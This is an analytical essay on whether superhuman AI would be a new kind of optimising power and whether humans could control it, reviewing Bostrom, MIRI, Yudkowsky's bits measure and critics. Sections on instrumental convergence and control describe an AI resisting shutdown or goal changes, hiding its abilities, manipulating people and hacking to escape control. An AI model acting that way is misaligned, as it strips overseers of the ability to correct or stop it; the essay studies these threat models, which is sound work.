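# Superhuman AI: whether it would be a new kind of optimising power, and whether humans could control it

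## The claim and the argument behind it

An AI system is superhuman at a task when it does that task better than the best humans. Chess programs reached that level long ago without causing any loss of control. Writers on AI risk are mainly concerned with systems that would outdo humans at nearly everything, including science, strategy and persuasion. Many of them hold that such a system would have a kind of power over the world that nothing before it has had, and that humans could neither direct it nor stop it. Some call this optimisation power, meaning roughly how unlikely an equally good outcome would have been without the system. Critics answer that the argument relies on loose analogies and that being intelligent is not the same as having power.

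The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to work on superhuman AI, illustrates the claim in its essay *The Problem*. It compares such AI to a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and who think ten thousand times faster than ordinary people, which gives them about two hundred years of thinking each week. If that nation fought the rest of humanity, MIRI expects the result would resemble a modern army fighting one from the eleventh century. MIRI concedes that experiments would slow the nation down, since fast thought does not make a cell culture grow faster, but it expects fast thinkers to get by with fewer tests and more simulation. It considers this comparison a minimum, because it expects superhuman AI to think better as well as faster.

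### What counts as superintelligence

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, was perhaps the first to set out the idea. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would design machines better than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and Good called the resulting series of improvements an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

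The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quoted Good's passage but stopped just before the proviso, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) included in *Superintelligence*. The proviso is odd because people would have to learn from the machine how to control it. Good was not pessimistic about this. He opened his paper by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He suggested valuing one at a "megakeynes", a million times an estimate of what the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth to the world, though he added that it was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative.

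The usual term now is superintelligence. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. A chess program does not meet this definition, and neither does a company or the scientific community. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but Bostrom did not count them as intellects, and they do many things worse than a single person does, such as holding a conversation. If large companies counted as superintelligences, people would already have long experience of living with them, and the claim would be much less novel.

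How far a system exceeds human intelligence also matters. Chalmers used "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. Someone can expect AI+ within a few years and still doubt that AI++ will follow. The claim about unstoppable steering is easiest to believe of AI++ and needs more defence for systems closer to AI+.

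### Agents, goals and shutdown

These definitions measure a system's ability and leave open how the system uses it. The worry about control concerns agents, which are systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal and adapt when something obstructs them. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which keeps trying to win whatever its opponent does and switches to another plan when one is blocked. A program that translates a page and then stops is not an agent in this sense. Many of the AI agents now in use are language models that a developer has connected to tools, such as a web browser, and given a task.

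MIRI argues that developers will keep building agents because long tasks require them. Surprises come up for months in a large engineering project, and only a system that returns to its goal after each one will complete the project.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that a superintelligent agent's intelligence would determine very little about its goals, a claim he called the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which can serve any end. A system could in principle be brilliant and have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it doesn't establish how likely a real superintelligence would be to have a strange goal.

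Some intermediate goals are easier to predict. Suppose, to take MIRI's example, that an agent's goal is to move a ball up a hill. If someone switches the agent off halfway, the ball probably stays where it is. An agent that ranks its options by how likely each is to get the ball to the top will therefore, other things equal, rank the options in which it keeps running above those in which it does not. It needs no fear of death for this. The same comparison covers changes to its goal. If its developers rewrite it to roll balls downhill, this ball is less likely to reach the top, so the rewrite scores badly by the goal that the agent has now. Extra energy, money and computing power raise the chance of success for almost any goal. Bostrom's name for the general pattern is the instrumental convergence thesis, and he listed five intermediate goals that fit it:

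- staying in existence
- keeping one's final goals unchanged
- becoming more intelligent
- improving technology
- acquiring resources

Even a goal with an obvious end point can lead an agent to keep seeking resources. Bostrom imagined an agent that has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to count them again and again, becoming slightly more confident in the total each time. If using extra resources has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop.

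This reasoning depends heavily on the qualification "other things equal", as Bostrom acknowledged. The agent's goal has to extend into the future. An agent may have reason to change its own goals, for instance so that partners can trust its promises. One with reliable advisers may gain little from more intelligence of its own, and one that lacks easy ways to gather resources, or that faces rivals of equal strength, may find expansion not worthwhile. A weak agent that resists shutdown will usually fail and end up worse off than if it had cooperated. That last case did little to reassure Bostrom, because the agent has this reason to cooperate only while cooperation serves its goals. Good behaviour from a weak system is therefore poor evidence of how it would behave once resistance could succeed.

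All this becomes dangerous if the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. Developers can cause misalignment by choosing the wrong target, as when they specify only some of what people value and a capable system sacrifices the rest. They can also choose a good target but end up training a system that has a different goal. MIRI illustrates this with human appetite. Natural selection favoured reproduction, but it produced creatures who like sugar and later invented junk food. MIRI considers the inability to instil any chosen goal the more basic problem, arguing that present training methods shape what a system does but give developers no way to verify what it pursues.

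### Why science, strategy and persuasion

A misaligned agent can do harm only if it has some power, meaning the ability to change the world as it wishes. Power depends on resources, access and permission as well as capability, and a new AI system starts with whatever its developers give it. The debate therefore concentrates on abilities that a system could use to gain the resources, access and permission it lacks. Bostrom's 2014 book lists six, which he calls cognitive superpowers. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, describes what each could be used for.

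| Cognitive superpower | What a system could use it for |
| --- | --- |
| Intelligence amplification | Raising its own intelligence |
| Strategising | Achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning support, steering people's decisions, escaping human control |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
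| Economic productivity | Making money to spend on the other items |

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation, so a system that could beat every human hacker one at a time would not yet qualify. A system need not start with all six superpowers. One that was strong only at AI research might use that strength to develop social skills.

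Science, strategy and persuasion cover most of this list. Intelligence amplification and technology research are both science and engineering. Hacking and moneymaking draw heavily on research and planning, and matter to the argument mainly as ways of getting computers and funds. Science gets so much attention because it creates means that nobody yet has. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* asks readers to imagine the discoveries of 1925 to 2025, including quantum theory, the structure of DNA and the theory of computation, arriving within a single decade. Persuasion gives a system the use of what people already own and the permissions they can grant, and strategy becomes important once somebody resists.

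### The argument in four premises

Chalmers recommended writing out speculative arguments as premises and a conclusion, because a critic then has to choose which premise to deny and can see what follows from denying it. The argument about superhuman AI requires four premises.

1. Abilities far above the human level are possible.
2. In science, strategy and persuasion, such abilities bring far greater command over outcomes.
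3. The increase amounts to a difference in kind, meaning that more human ability, time or numbers could not match it in practice.
4. Humans could not control a system with that advantage.

Control means that humans can direct, correct or stop a system when they choose to. The conclusion is that if anyone builds such a system, humans will not be able to control it. None of the four premises depends on a date or on Good's intelligence explosion. An explosion would leave less time to react, but a system that took fifty years to build could satisfy all four.

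**Abilities far above the human level are possible.** Supporters of this premise argue that nothing marks the human level as a natural stopping place. MIRI points out that the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain, whereas developers can often enlarge a computer by connecting more chips. It adds that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, went from knowing nothing about the game to surpassing every human player in three days. Bostrom compared AI progress to a train that is unlikely even to slow down at "Humanville Station". Chalmers granted that physics sets limits but thought it unlikely that human brains are close to them. The main objection is that intelligence may not be a single quantity that a system can have far more of. If so, superhuman play at Go is little evidence of how far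 the best possible performance in diplomacy or biology exceeds the best human performance.

**Such abilities bring far greater command over outcomes.** In a short essay, *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) credited humanity's dominant position to its brains and suggested that brain power is the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. If he is right, the returns to intelligence (the gain in results from a given increase in ability) should be large. Reviewing Bostrom's later book of the same title, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared had brought no such gain in power. He asked whether a supercomputer's advantage over a person might be only like an elephant's over a mouse.

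**The increase amounts to a difference in kind.** MIRI's nation of fast scientists shows why this premise needs the words "in practice". Ordinary scientists could presumably match a week of that nation's thinking if they had two hundred years, but they could not do it within a week, even if more were hired or they all worked harder. Greater numbers and better quality of thought could also create such a gap. Sceptics reply that people today can do so much more than people 20,000 years ago because knowledge and tools have accumulated, with little or no change in the brain. They argue that AI may be another step in that process, and that human users would share in it.

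**Humans could not control a system with that advantage.** MIRI expects a superintelligent adversary to conceal its abilities, make itself undetectable or indispensable, and prepare several ways to win, only one of which has to work. One objection is that humans build the system and decide beforehand what it can access, so they could keep control by withholding access. MIRI answers that a system buried underground without a network connection would be harmless but also useless, and that people build AI to change the world, so they give it access. This is a good reply to proposals for total isolation, but it is weaker against arrangements in which a system gets limited access and people or other programs check its work, and much of the practical disagreement about control is about such arrangements.

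To conclude that catastrophe would follow, the argument must also assume that the superintelligence is misaligned. MIRI divides the danger into motive and ability, and the four premises deal only with ability. A superintelligence that reliably pursued what people want could satisfy all four premises and do no harm, even though nobody could stop it. MIRI thinks that outcome is very unlikely under present methods, and its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not act soon. In the 2009 essay, Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be extraordinarily good at inventing, planning and persuading, but called it an open question whether the consequences would be good or bad.

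## Optimisation power and how it is measured

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed a numerical measure of optimisation power in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He starts from the observation that a system with goals makes unlikely things happen. Joining the parts of a car at random would almost certainly produce something that does not drive, because only a very small fraction of the possible arrangements are working cars. The smaller the fraction of arrangements that meet a goal, the more optimisation power it takes to produce one of them.

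The calculation has four steps:

1. List the possible outcomes and rank them by the optimiser's preferences.
2. Find the outcome that the optimiser achieved.
3. Add up the probabilities that this outcome and all those at least as good would have had without the optimiser. These probabilities are the baseline.
4. Take the logarithm of the total to base 2 and drop the minus sign. The result is in bits.

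As a formula:

optimisation power = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good, without the optimiser)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives an example in which a system achieves the second best of eight outcomes. If all eight are equally likely, the chance of doing at least that well is 2/8, or 1/4, and −log₂(1/4) is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits, and the worst would score 0 because every outcome is at least as good as the worst.

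Suppose a room contains eleven objects, and each independently has an even chance of being in place without a robot's help. The chance that all eleven are in place is 1 in 2,048, or 1 in 2¹¹, so a robot that tidies the room scores 11 bits. If it leaves one object on the floor, its score drops to about 7.4 bits, because 12 of the 2,048 equally likely arrangements are at least that tidy. Putting away the last object adds about 3.6 bits, far more than an eleventh of the total, because the score depends on how rare the result is, not on how much of the job is complete.

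Scores for unrelated tasks add up, so two such rooms are worth 22 bits. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that a machine can therefore double its score by solving the same puzzle twice, without being any better at puzzles. The commenter suggested measuring an optimiser's strength by its expected score per attempt.

The score also has little to do with how much of the world a system changes, so an agent could do enormous damage and still score low. Another commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next toss. It can score about 1 bit at most, even if it vaporises the coin and then encloses a star in solar collectors to power endless checks that the coin is gone.

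### How much speed is worth

The same arithmetic gives an estimate of how much optimisation power a system gains from speed alone. Suppose a system draws outcomes at random from the baseline and keeps the best. Each draw has a 1 in 2^b chance of hitting a b-bit target, so the system needs 2^b draws on average, and N draws reach about log₂ N bits. A system that works s times faster makes sN draws in the same time, which reach about log₂(sN) = log₂ N + log₂ s bits. The extra speed adds log₂ s bits, however long the original search was.

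| Increase in speed | Bits gained by blind search |
| --- | --- |
| Ten thousand times (MIRI's nation of fast scientists) | 13.3 |
| A million times | 19.9 |
| A billion times | 29.9 |
| A trillion times | 39.9 |

Extra machines bring the same gain, since a million computers make a million times as many draws as one.

Better methods can bring much larger gains. A robot that can check each object separately needs at most eleven corrections to tidy the room, while random rearrangement takes an average of 2,048 tries. With a hundred objects, the robot needs at most a hundred corrections, while random rearrangement would take about 40 trillion years at a billion tries a second.

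Knowledge has a similar effect. Each bit of information about where a target lies halves the space left to search, so *Exorcizing the Speed Prior* treats the time saved as exponential in the amount of built-in knowledge. Twenty bits of relevant knowledge help a blind searcher as much as running about a million times faster. Knowing which way is downhill also helps. According to *Everyday Lessons from High-Dimensional Optimization*, a searcher that tries every direction in turn on an n-dimensional slope makes progress with only about 1/n of its effort.

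Some people expect little from superhuman AI because of the logarithm. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) presents their argument as one of three rival positions, without endorsing it. If w units of work improve an AI by log w, a million units improve it by about 20. Reinvesting those 20 brings the total to 1,000,020 units, whose logarithm is still about 20, so self-improvement stalls almost at once. On this view, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish only logarithmically more than one copy.

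The derivation above does not support so strong a conclusion, because it covers blind search, and neither scientists nor AI systems search blindly. It shows only that a system that does more of the same blind search, however fast, gains bits very slowly. A small gain in bits also need not mean a small gain in results. Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that slight advantages in intelligence can bring disproportionate returns, so steep computing requirements do not show that AI will be weak.

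### Choosing a baseline

There is often more than one reasonable view of what would have happened without the optimiser. If a cleaner visits often enough to give the room an even chance of being tidy anyway, the robot scores 1 bit instead of 11 for the same work. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* allows the baseline to be what one expects if the system either does nothing or takes some default action. A commenter there objected that finding the right baseline is nearly the whole problem. A taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and anyone who can assign the correct probability in each place already knows most of what there is to know about how hard it is to get one.

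The choice of baseline matters a great deal when we compare AI systems with people. Suppose a random molecule has a 1 in 2⁶⁰ chance of working as well as the best drug that chemists have found for some disease, and a 1 in 2⁶⁵ chance of working as well as a drug that an AI system has designed. Against a baseline of random molecules, the two drugs score 60 and 65 bits, which looks close. Now suppose the baseline is what the chemists would have found in another ten years. If they had a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching the AI system's drug, that drug scores about 10 bits and their present drug scores 0. Both baselines are legitimate, but only the second isolates what the AI system added.

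Yudkowsky thought that people judge solutions against a human baseline without noticing. They give no credit for a solution that seems obvious to them, however hard a chimpanzee would find it. In 2008 he gave this as one reason why many people said AI had made no progress.

Things that nobody would call optimisers can also score highly. *Defining optimization*, a page about agent foundations (the mathematical study of goal-directed systems), reports that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimising system and uses a bottle cap as a difficult case. The cap keeps water in a tiny region when it could otherwise end up almost anywhere, which counts as a very improbable result if one treats water in the bottle as the goal.

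Any event can score highly if the goal is chosen afterwards. For example, thirty coin tosses score 30 bits if the goal is defined as the exact sequence that came up. To prevent this, Yudkowsky credits a system with a goal only when doing so shortens the description of its behaviour, including behaviour not yet observed. Someone who knows that a chess program's goal is to win can predict how the game will end without predicting the program's moves. A goal invented to fit thirty coin tosses doesn't help predict the next one.

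### Trials, cost and difficulty

The formula has no term for the number of attempts, the time or the computing power used. A commenter on Yudkowsky's earlier post *Optimization* (2008) pointed out that the best method would then usually be exhaustive search, which tries every possibility. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2011) says people underappreciate that brute force, the simplest algorithm to discover, also gives the most accurate solutions to the hardest computational problems. But brute force is so inefficient that people rarely consider it for hard problems unless they are small.

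A discussion under *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) produced a partial defence. If the score belongs to a whole system, including its hardware and available time, it indirectly reflects the resources a search needs. For example, an AI that will be destroyed in a year unless it produces something scores nothing if its exhaustive search would take longer. This defence works, but it means that the same search scores differently when run for ten minutes than for ten years. The score then describes a particular machine in a particular situation and can't be used to rank algorithms in the abstract.

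Targets of the same size can also differ hugely in difficulty. Another commenter in that discussion compared subtraction with finding values that make a long logical formula true. A random guess can have the same chance of solving either problem, but a pocket calculator can do the subtraction, while nobody knows a method that solves all such formulas quickly.

A commenter named Toby put a similar case to Yudkowsky, in which the task is to write 10 million ones and zeros so that no two neighbouring digits differ. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimisation. Writing 10 million digits that make a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file counts as fewer bits, because far more strings qualify, yet it seems much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the digit task looks trivial only because a person sees at once that a short program will do it.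 A system that tried random strings, with a tester that answered only pass or fail, would find the digit task harder than the song. He concluded that how impressive a solution seems to humans is a separate matter, which depends on how humans search.

His reply preserves the measure as a description of how narrow a target is, but it also means that nobody can work out from the bits alone how capable a system had to be to hit that target.

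### A ranking without values

An optimiser's score depends only on the order of its preferences, not on how much better one outcome is than the next. *How to measure optimisation power* describes an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, so the AI would be nothing to fear. One commenter gave a similar example with numbers. If half of all solutions achieve at least 99 per cent of the greatest possible value, 1 bit is enough to get one of them, and another 100 bits can add very little. Conversely, a small lead in bits can bring a much better result when a rare solution is worth vastly more than the common ones.

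An obvious fix is to use utilities, which are numbers for how strongly an agent prefers each outcome. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried several versions and found none satisfactory, because utility has no natural zero or unit. Adding 3 to every utility, or multiplying them all by 5, doesn't change an agent's choices, so it shouldn't change the score either.

One idea was to replace the share of probability with a share of expected utility, which is the fraction of the utility expected by default that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Adding a constant to every utility changes that share. Measuring utility upwards from the worst outcome removes this fault, but the score then depends on how bad the worst outcome is, even if it could never happen. For example, if four equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the best one supplies 3 of the total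 of 6, or half, and scores 1 bit. Including an impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000 makes each of the four measured utilities 1,000 higher, so the best one supplies 1,003 of 4,006, or about a quarter, and scores about 2 bits.

Another attempt drew on John Wentworth's result that maximising expected utility is equivalent to minimising expected description length, in a code that gives better outcomes shorter descriptions. Description length is measured in bits, but a one-bit difference in length is just a one-unit difference in utility, so doubling every utility doubles the score.

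The repair may not be needed for every purpose. A commenter on the 2023 post argued that utilities matter only to agents that choose between gambles, such as a 70 per cent chance of a good outcome and a 60 per cent chance of a better one. Natural selection optimises without weighing gambles, so a ranking of outcomes may be enough to describe it. But a ranking leaves out the size of an AI system's effects, which matters for judging whether the system is dangerous.

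### Intelligence, wealth and power

The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power* that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals, and that it was unclear how optimisation power differed from them. Another commenter gave the example of a village idiot who is told the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can then bring about more improbable outcomes than Einstein could, though he is no cleverer than before. Conversely, a brilliant AI on a computer with sensors but no way of affecting anything outside it steers nothing and scores 0.

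Yudkowsky answered that he did not equate intelligence with raw bits, and the next day he published his own definition of intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* builds up this definition in stages. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, had optimisation power only on a chessboard. Humans can work across domains. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can study both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Natural selection also works across many domains, but human engineers work faster and with less computation, so Yudkowsky added efficiency to the definition.

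Yudkowsky had suggested measuring efficiency by dividing the bits by the resources used. Hanson thought this made little sense and preferred what economists call a production function, which gives a system's output on a task as a function of its inputs and features. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky conceded that the division was "very naive" and gave an example in which one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both average 40 bits per trillion operations, but they need not be equally well designed.

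Suppose one mind reaches 40 bits with a trillion operations and another reaches 80 bits with two trillion. If each operation were one random trial, a trillion would reach about 40 bits and two trillion about 41. The first mind could therefore be guessing blindly, while the second must have a far better method. Yudkowsky accepted that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs have no ranking.

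He had reasons for not simply adopting Hanson's approach. Economists can compare different inputs and outputs by their market prices, but these depend on the judgement of buyers and sellers, and a more intelligent system might value the same resources quite differently. Ideas are also hard to count, since two copies of a design are worth little more than one.

Defining intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation only partly answers Hanson's objection. It separates intelligence from wealth to the extent that someone can list what a system started with. This is feasible for money and computer time, but authority and trust are much harder to count. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* argues that real-world power comes more from authority and trust than from clever scheming, and gives Donald Trump's authority as president as an example. Yudkowsky could reply that a system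 that destroys humanity has done so whether or not anyone calls it intelligent. But forecasting whether a new AI system could do that requires separating what it can do by ability alone from what it can do only because of what people have given it, and a raw count of bits combines the two.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version, universal intelligence, puts an agent into every environment that a computer program could generate and adds up how well it does:

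universal intelligence = the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−K) × V

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, with a maximum of 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. Simpler environments therefore count for more, and one with a 10-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit program.

This approach avoids several problems with Yudkowsky's measure. It accounts for breadth, because an agent that can only play chess will fail in nearly every other environment. It uses the size of rewards instead of a ranking. It also deals with Hanson's objection more directly, since every agent faces the same environments and none starts with more resources.

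Legg and Hutter's measure replaces the choice of a baseline with the choice of how to weight environments, and the program lengths it uses depend on the programming language. The formula ignores computing time, so an agent can earn a high score through calculations that no real machine could finish. No computer can calculate an agent's exact score, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for every environment. An average over all computable worlds may also be a poor guide to performance in this one. Yudkowsky's measure is suited to judging how improbable a particular outcome was, and Legg and Hutter's to judging how good an agent is in general.

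### Bostrom's growth equation

Bostrom uses the phrase "optimisation power" for something else. His 2014 book contains this equation:

rate of growth in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Here optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into making a system more intelligent. The effort can come from the developers, the rest of the world or the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve the system further. If the system's effort on itself is proportional to its intelligence, its intelligence grows exponentially when recalcitrance stays constant, and linearly when recalcitrance rises in proportion to its intelligence.

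Bostrom's optimisation power is the effort put into improving a system, whereas Yudkowsky's bits measure the result. A large team could apply a great deal of optimisation power in Bostrom's sense for years and hardly improve its system. Yudkowsky sometimes used the phrase much as Bostrom does, as when he described the history of life as "optimization power in, and optimized products out" in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008). A claim that AI will supply enormous optimisation power could therefore mean either that AI systems will put great effort into designing better AI, or that they will bring about outcomes that would otherwise have been very unlikely.

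### A continuous scale

Each additional bit in a system's score means that the system can hit a target half the size, whether the score rises from 20 to 21 or from 60 to 61. No particular score marks the start of a new kind of optimising power.

Even a very large gap is not by itself a difference in kind. Blind searchers would need about 10⁹⁰ times as many trials to close a gap of 300 bits, more than any number of people or machines could run. But a beginner programmer can close a gap of nearly ten million bits on Toby's digit task with a few lines of code. Whether more human ability, time or numbers could match an AI system in practice depends on the methods each side has, which a score in bits does not measure.

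## What would make the difference one of kind

A system can be far better than people only at tasks with headroom, which is the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance. Noughts and crosses has none, because any careful player can force a draw and no amount of intelligence improves on that. The first premise of the argument is true only if there is a lot of headroom in tasks that matter.

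### Headroom above the human level

Some of MIRI's reasons for thinking that AI could exceed the human level concern only speed. Fast transistors could let a machine do the same thinking sooner, and the ease of copying software, which Bostrom adds, could let many machines do it at once. Neither fact shows that better thinking is possible. Working memory, which MIRI also mentions, is a less clear case, because a mind that can hold a whole computer program in view might notice connections that a person reading it page by page would miss.

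The birth canal's limit on brain size comes closer to showing headroom. If MIRI is right, brains stopped growing for a reason unrelated to how useful a larger one would have been. That removes one reason to think the human level is special, but leaves open how much more a larger brain would achieve. Mental arithmetic, another of MIRI's examples, has enormous headroom, but calculators, which people own, already exploit it.

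The best evidence comes from tasks where machines have overtaken people. MIRI notes that in about a year Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. If the best human play had been nearly perfect, the programs could not have surpassed it by a clear margin.

A match in July 2026 gives a rough idea of how far Go programs are ahead of the best humans. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. He started each game with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18.5 points, and won the series 2–1, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin had said before the match that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" but that three stones would favour him.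 Afterwards he was not confident that he could win consistently with two.

The best human therefore seems to be about two stones weaker than KataGo, which is roughly the gap between amateurs two ranks apart. The gap between the best human and perfect play is at least that large, since KataGo is not perfect either. Some analysts had expected a human to need six stones. The commentator Park Jung-sang credited the result to ten years of training with AI programs, and thought even three stones would have been difficult without it. People can evidently close some of the gap by learning from AI.

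In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly asks why the limit of intelligence could not lie at the human level or slightly above it. He reasons that no physical quantity is infinite, so intelligence must have a limit too. That is plausible, but it doesn't place the limit near the human level, and in Go the limit clearly isn't there. Kelly's question is harder to answer for tasks such as diplomacy, which has no fixed rules and doesn't let a program play millions of practice games against itself, as Go does.

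### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, another summary from the reading group on the book, sets out:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. Adding members or organising them better improves it.
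- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, even if it is no faster than they are.

Adding more workers can often achieve the same result as working faster. Suppose someone wants the shortest round trip through 15 cities. There are about 43.6 billion possible routes. A person who checked one every minute would need about 83,000 years, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need 44 seconds. But if everyone on Earth shared the work, each checking one route a minute, they could finish in under six minutes.

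Extra people can speed up a task when its parts don't have to be done in order. If each calculation needs the answer to the one before, extra people save no time, but a faster mind still finishes sooner. Groups also lose time to communication. *Superintelligence 5* concludes that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group at anything the group can do. Groups benefit from members with different knowledge and approaches, but a single fast mind could try different approaches one after another.

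Adding scientists may be an especially poor substitute for improving the quality of thought. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* claimed to have found, from four lists of major advances, that advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists rose by about as much, in which case the extra scientists added almost nothing. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries, leaving harder ones for later scientists. The commenter had not published his data, and his figures can't be used to tell which explanation is right. If he is right, though, even a modest improvement in the quality of thought could achieve something that hiring more scientists would not.

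Bostrom also distinguishes a superintelligence's direct reach, which is what it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which is what it can do by first building something else. A fast mind could design a better mind, and a large group could design a faster one, so he expects all three forms of superintelligence to have the same indirect reach. By the same reasoning, humanity has that indirect reach too if it can build any of them. So what people could eventually do with machines they have yet to build is a poor guide to whether they could match a system that already exists.

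### Three tests

People who call a difference one of kind may mean several things, and a system can satisfy one meaning without the others. Three tests keep them apart:

- **The numbers test.** Can the system do something that no number of people could do in any practical time?
- **The threshold test.** Do new abilities appear once a system passes a certain point?
- **The contest test.** Would the system win almost every time, in any contest?

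The numbers test is closest to the third premise, and its result depends on the deadline. A system that designs a vaccine in a week, when people would need ten years, passes the test during a fast epidemic but may fail it when nobody is in a hurry.

The threshold test is easy to misread, because steady improvement can produce a sudden change in results. Suppose a project has 100 steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. A system that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete the project about 0.6 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it will succeed 37 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent, 90 per cent of the time. Someone who looked only at finished projects would see an ability appear suddenly, although the system had only become more reliable at each step. Such a threshold can matter a great deal in practice, but crossing it doesn't require a new kind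 of thinking.

The contest test can also be passed by degrees. Chess organisations rank players with Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. If the stronger player leads by D points, the formula is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Small improvements, none of them a change in kind, can add up to a decisive advantage. If each chess program in a series is rated 40 points above the last, its expected score against its predecessor is only about 0.56, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. A spectator might need many games to notice the improvement. After ten such steps, the newest program leads the original by 400 points and has an expected score of 0.91 against it. After thirty, the lead is 1,200 points and the expected score is 0.999, so the newest program should win practically every game.

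A player who is almost certain to win any one game may still lose at least once over many games. With no draws, an opponent who has a 1 in 1,000 chance per game has a 63 per cent chance of winning at least once in 1,000 games, which matters if a single win is enough. The formula also assumes that both sides start level, and a large enough head start can cancel a rating gap. Because the formula gives each player one number, it implies that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C, which may not be true in real contests.

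### Whether people can already understand everything

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, denies that any mind could differ in kind from human minds. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, excerpted in the forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he answers the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that some of reality may be beyond human brains as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch says that if the obstacle is speed or memory, people can overcome it with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If it is something else, then the world is not fully explicable, an idea he regards as equivalent to an appeal to the supernatural.

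Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, make a related comparison with Turing-completeness. A computer is Turing-complete if, given enough time and memory, it can run any program that any other computer can run. Even very simple machines can meet this condition. In a cellular automaton, for example, each cell on a grid stores a tiny amount of information and follows a fixed rule about its neighbours, yet enough cells together can simulate any computer. Once a system is Turing-complete, what it can do is limited by its total resources rather than by the complexity of its individual parts.

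They suggest that people crossed a similar line, and that individual intelligence has not limited humanity since language developed. By their rough figures, the scientific revolution led to a 10,000-fold increase in economic output with no improvement in brains. They doubt that AI will cross a second line and surpass people as people surpass other animals. They describe Bostrom's speed superintelligence as a faster processor and his collective superintelligence as many processors working in parallel. They consider quality superintelligence poorly defined and presume that it would have to emerge from enough speed and parallelism.

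If they and Deutsch are right, superhuman AI fails the threshold test but could still pass the other two, because Turing-completeness does not depend on how long a program takes. Even Kelly, who does not believe in superhuman AI, points out that no real computer has unlimited time or memory, and that survival can depend on timing. In an interview with Patel, in *David Deutsch*, Deutsch concedes that people could not solve some route-planning problems within the age of the universe. But he argues that anyone who builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain can use the same technology to speed up human thought.

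Patel doubts that people can easily expand the speed and memory of their brains. This seems right, at least for the tools people have now. A person with a fast computer gets quick answers to the questions they thought of asking, but they still read, judge and decide at human speed. Barak and Edelman acknowledge that chess and Go programs no longer need a person involved.

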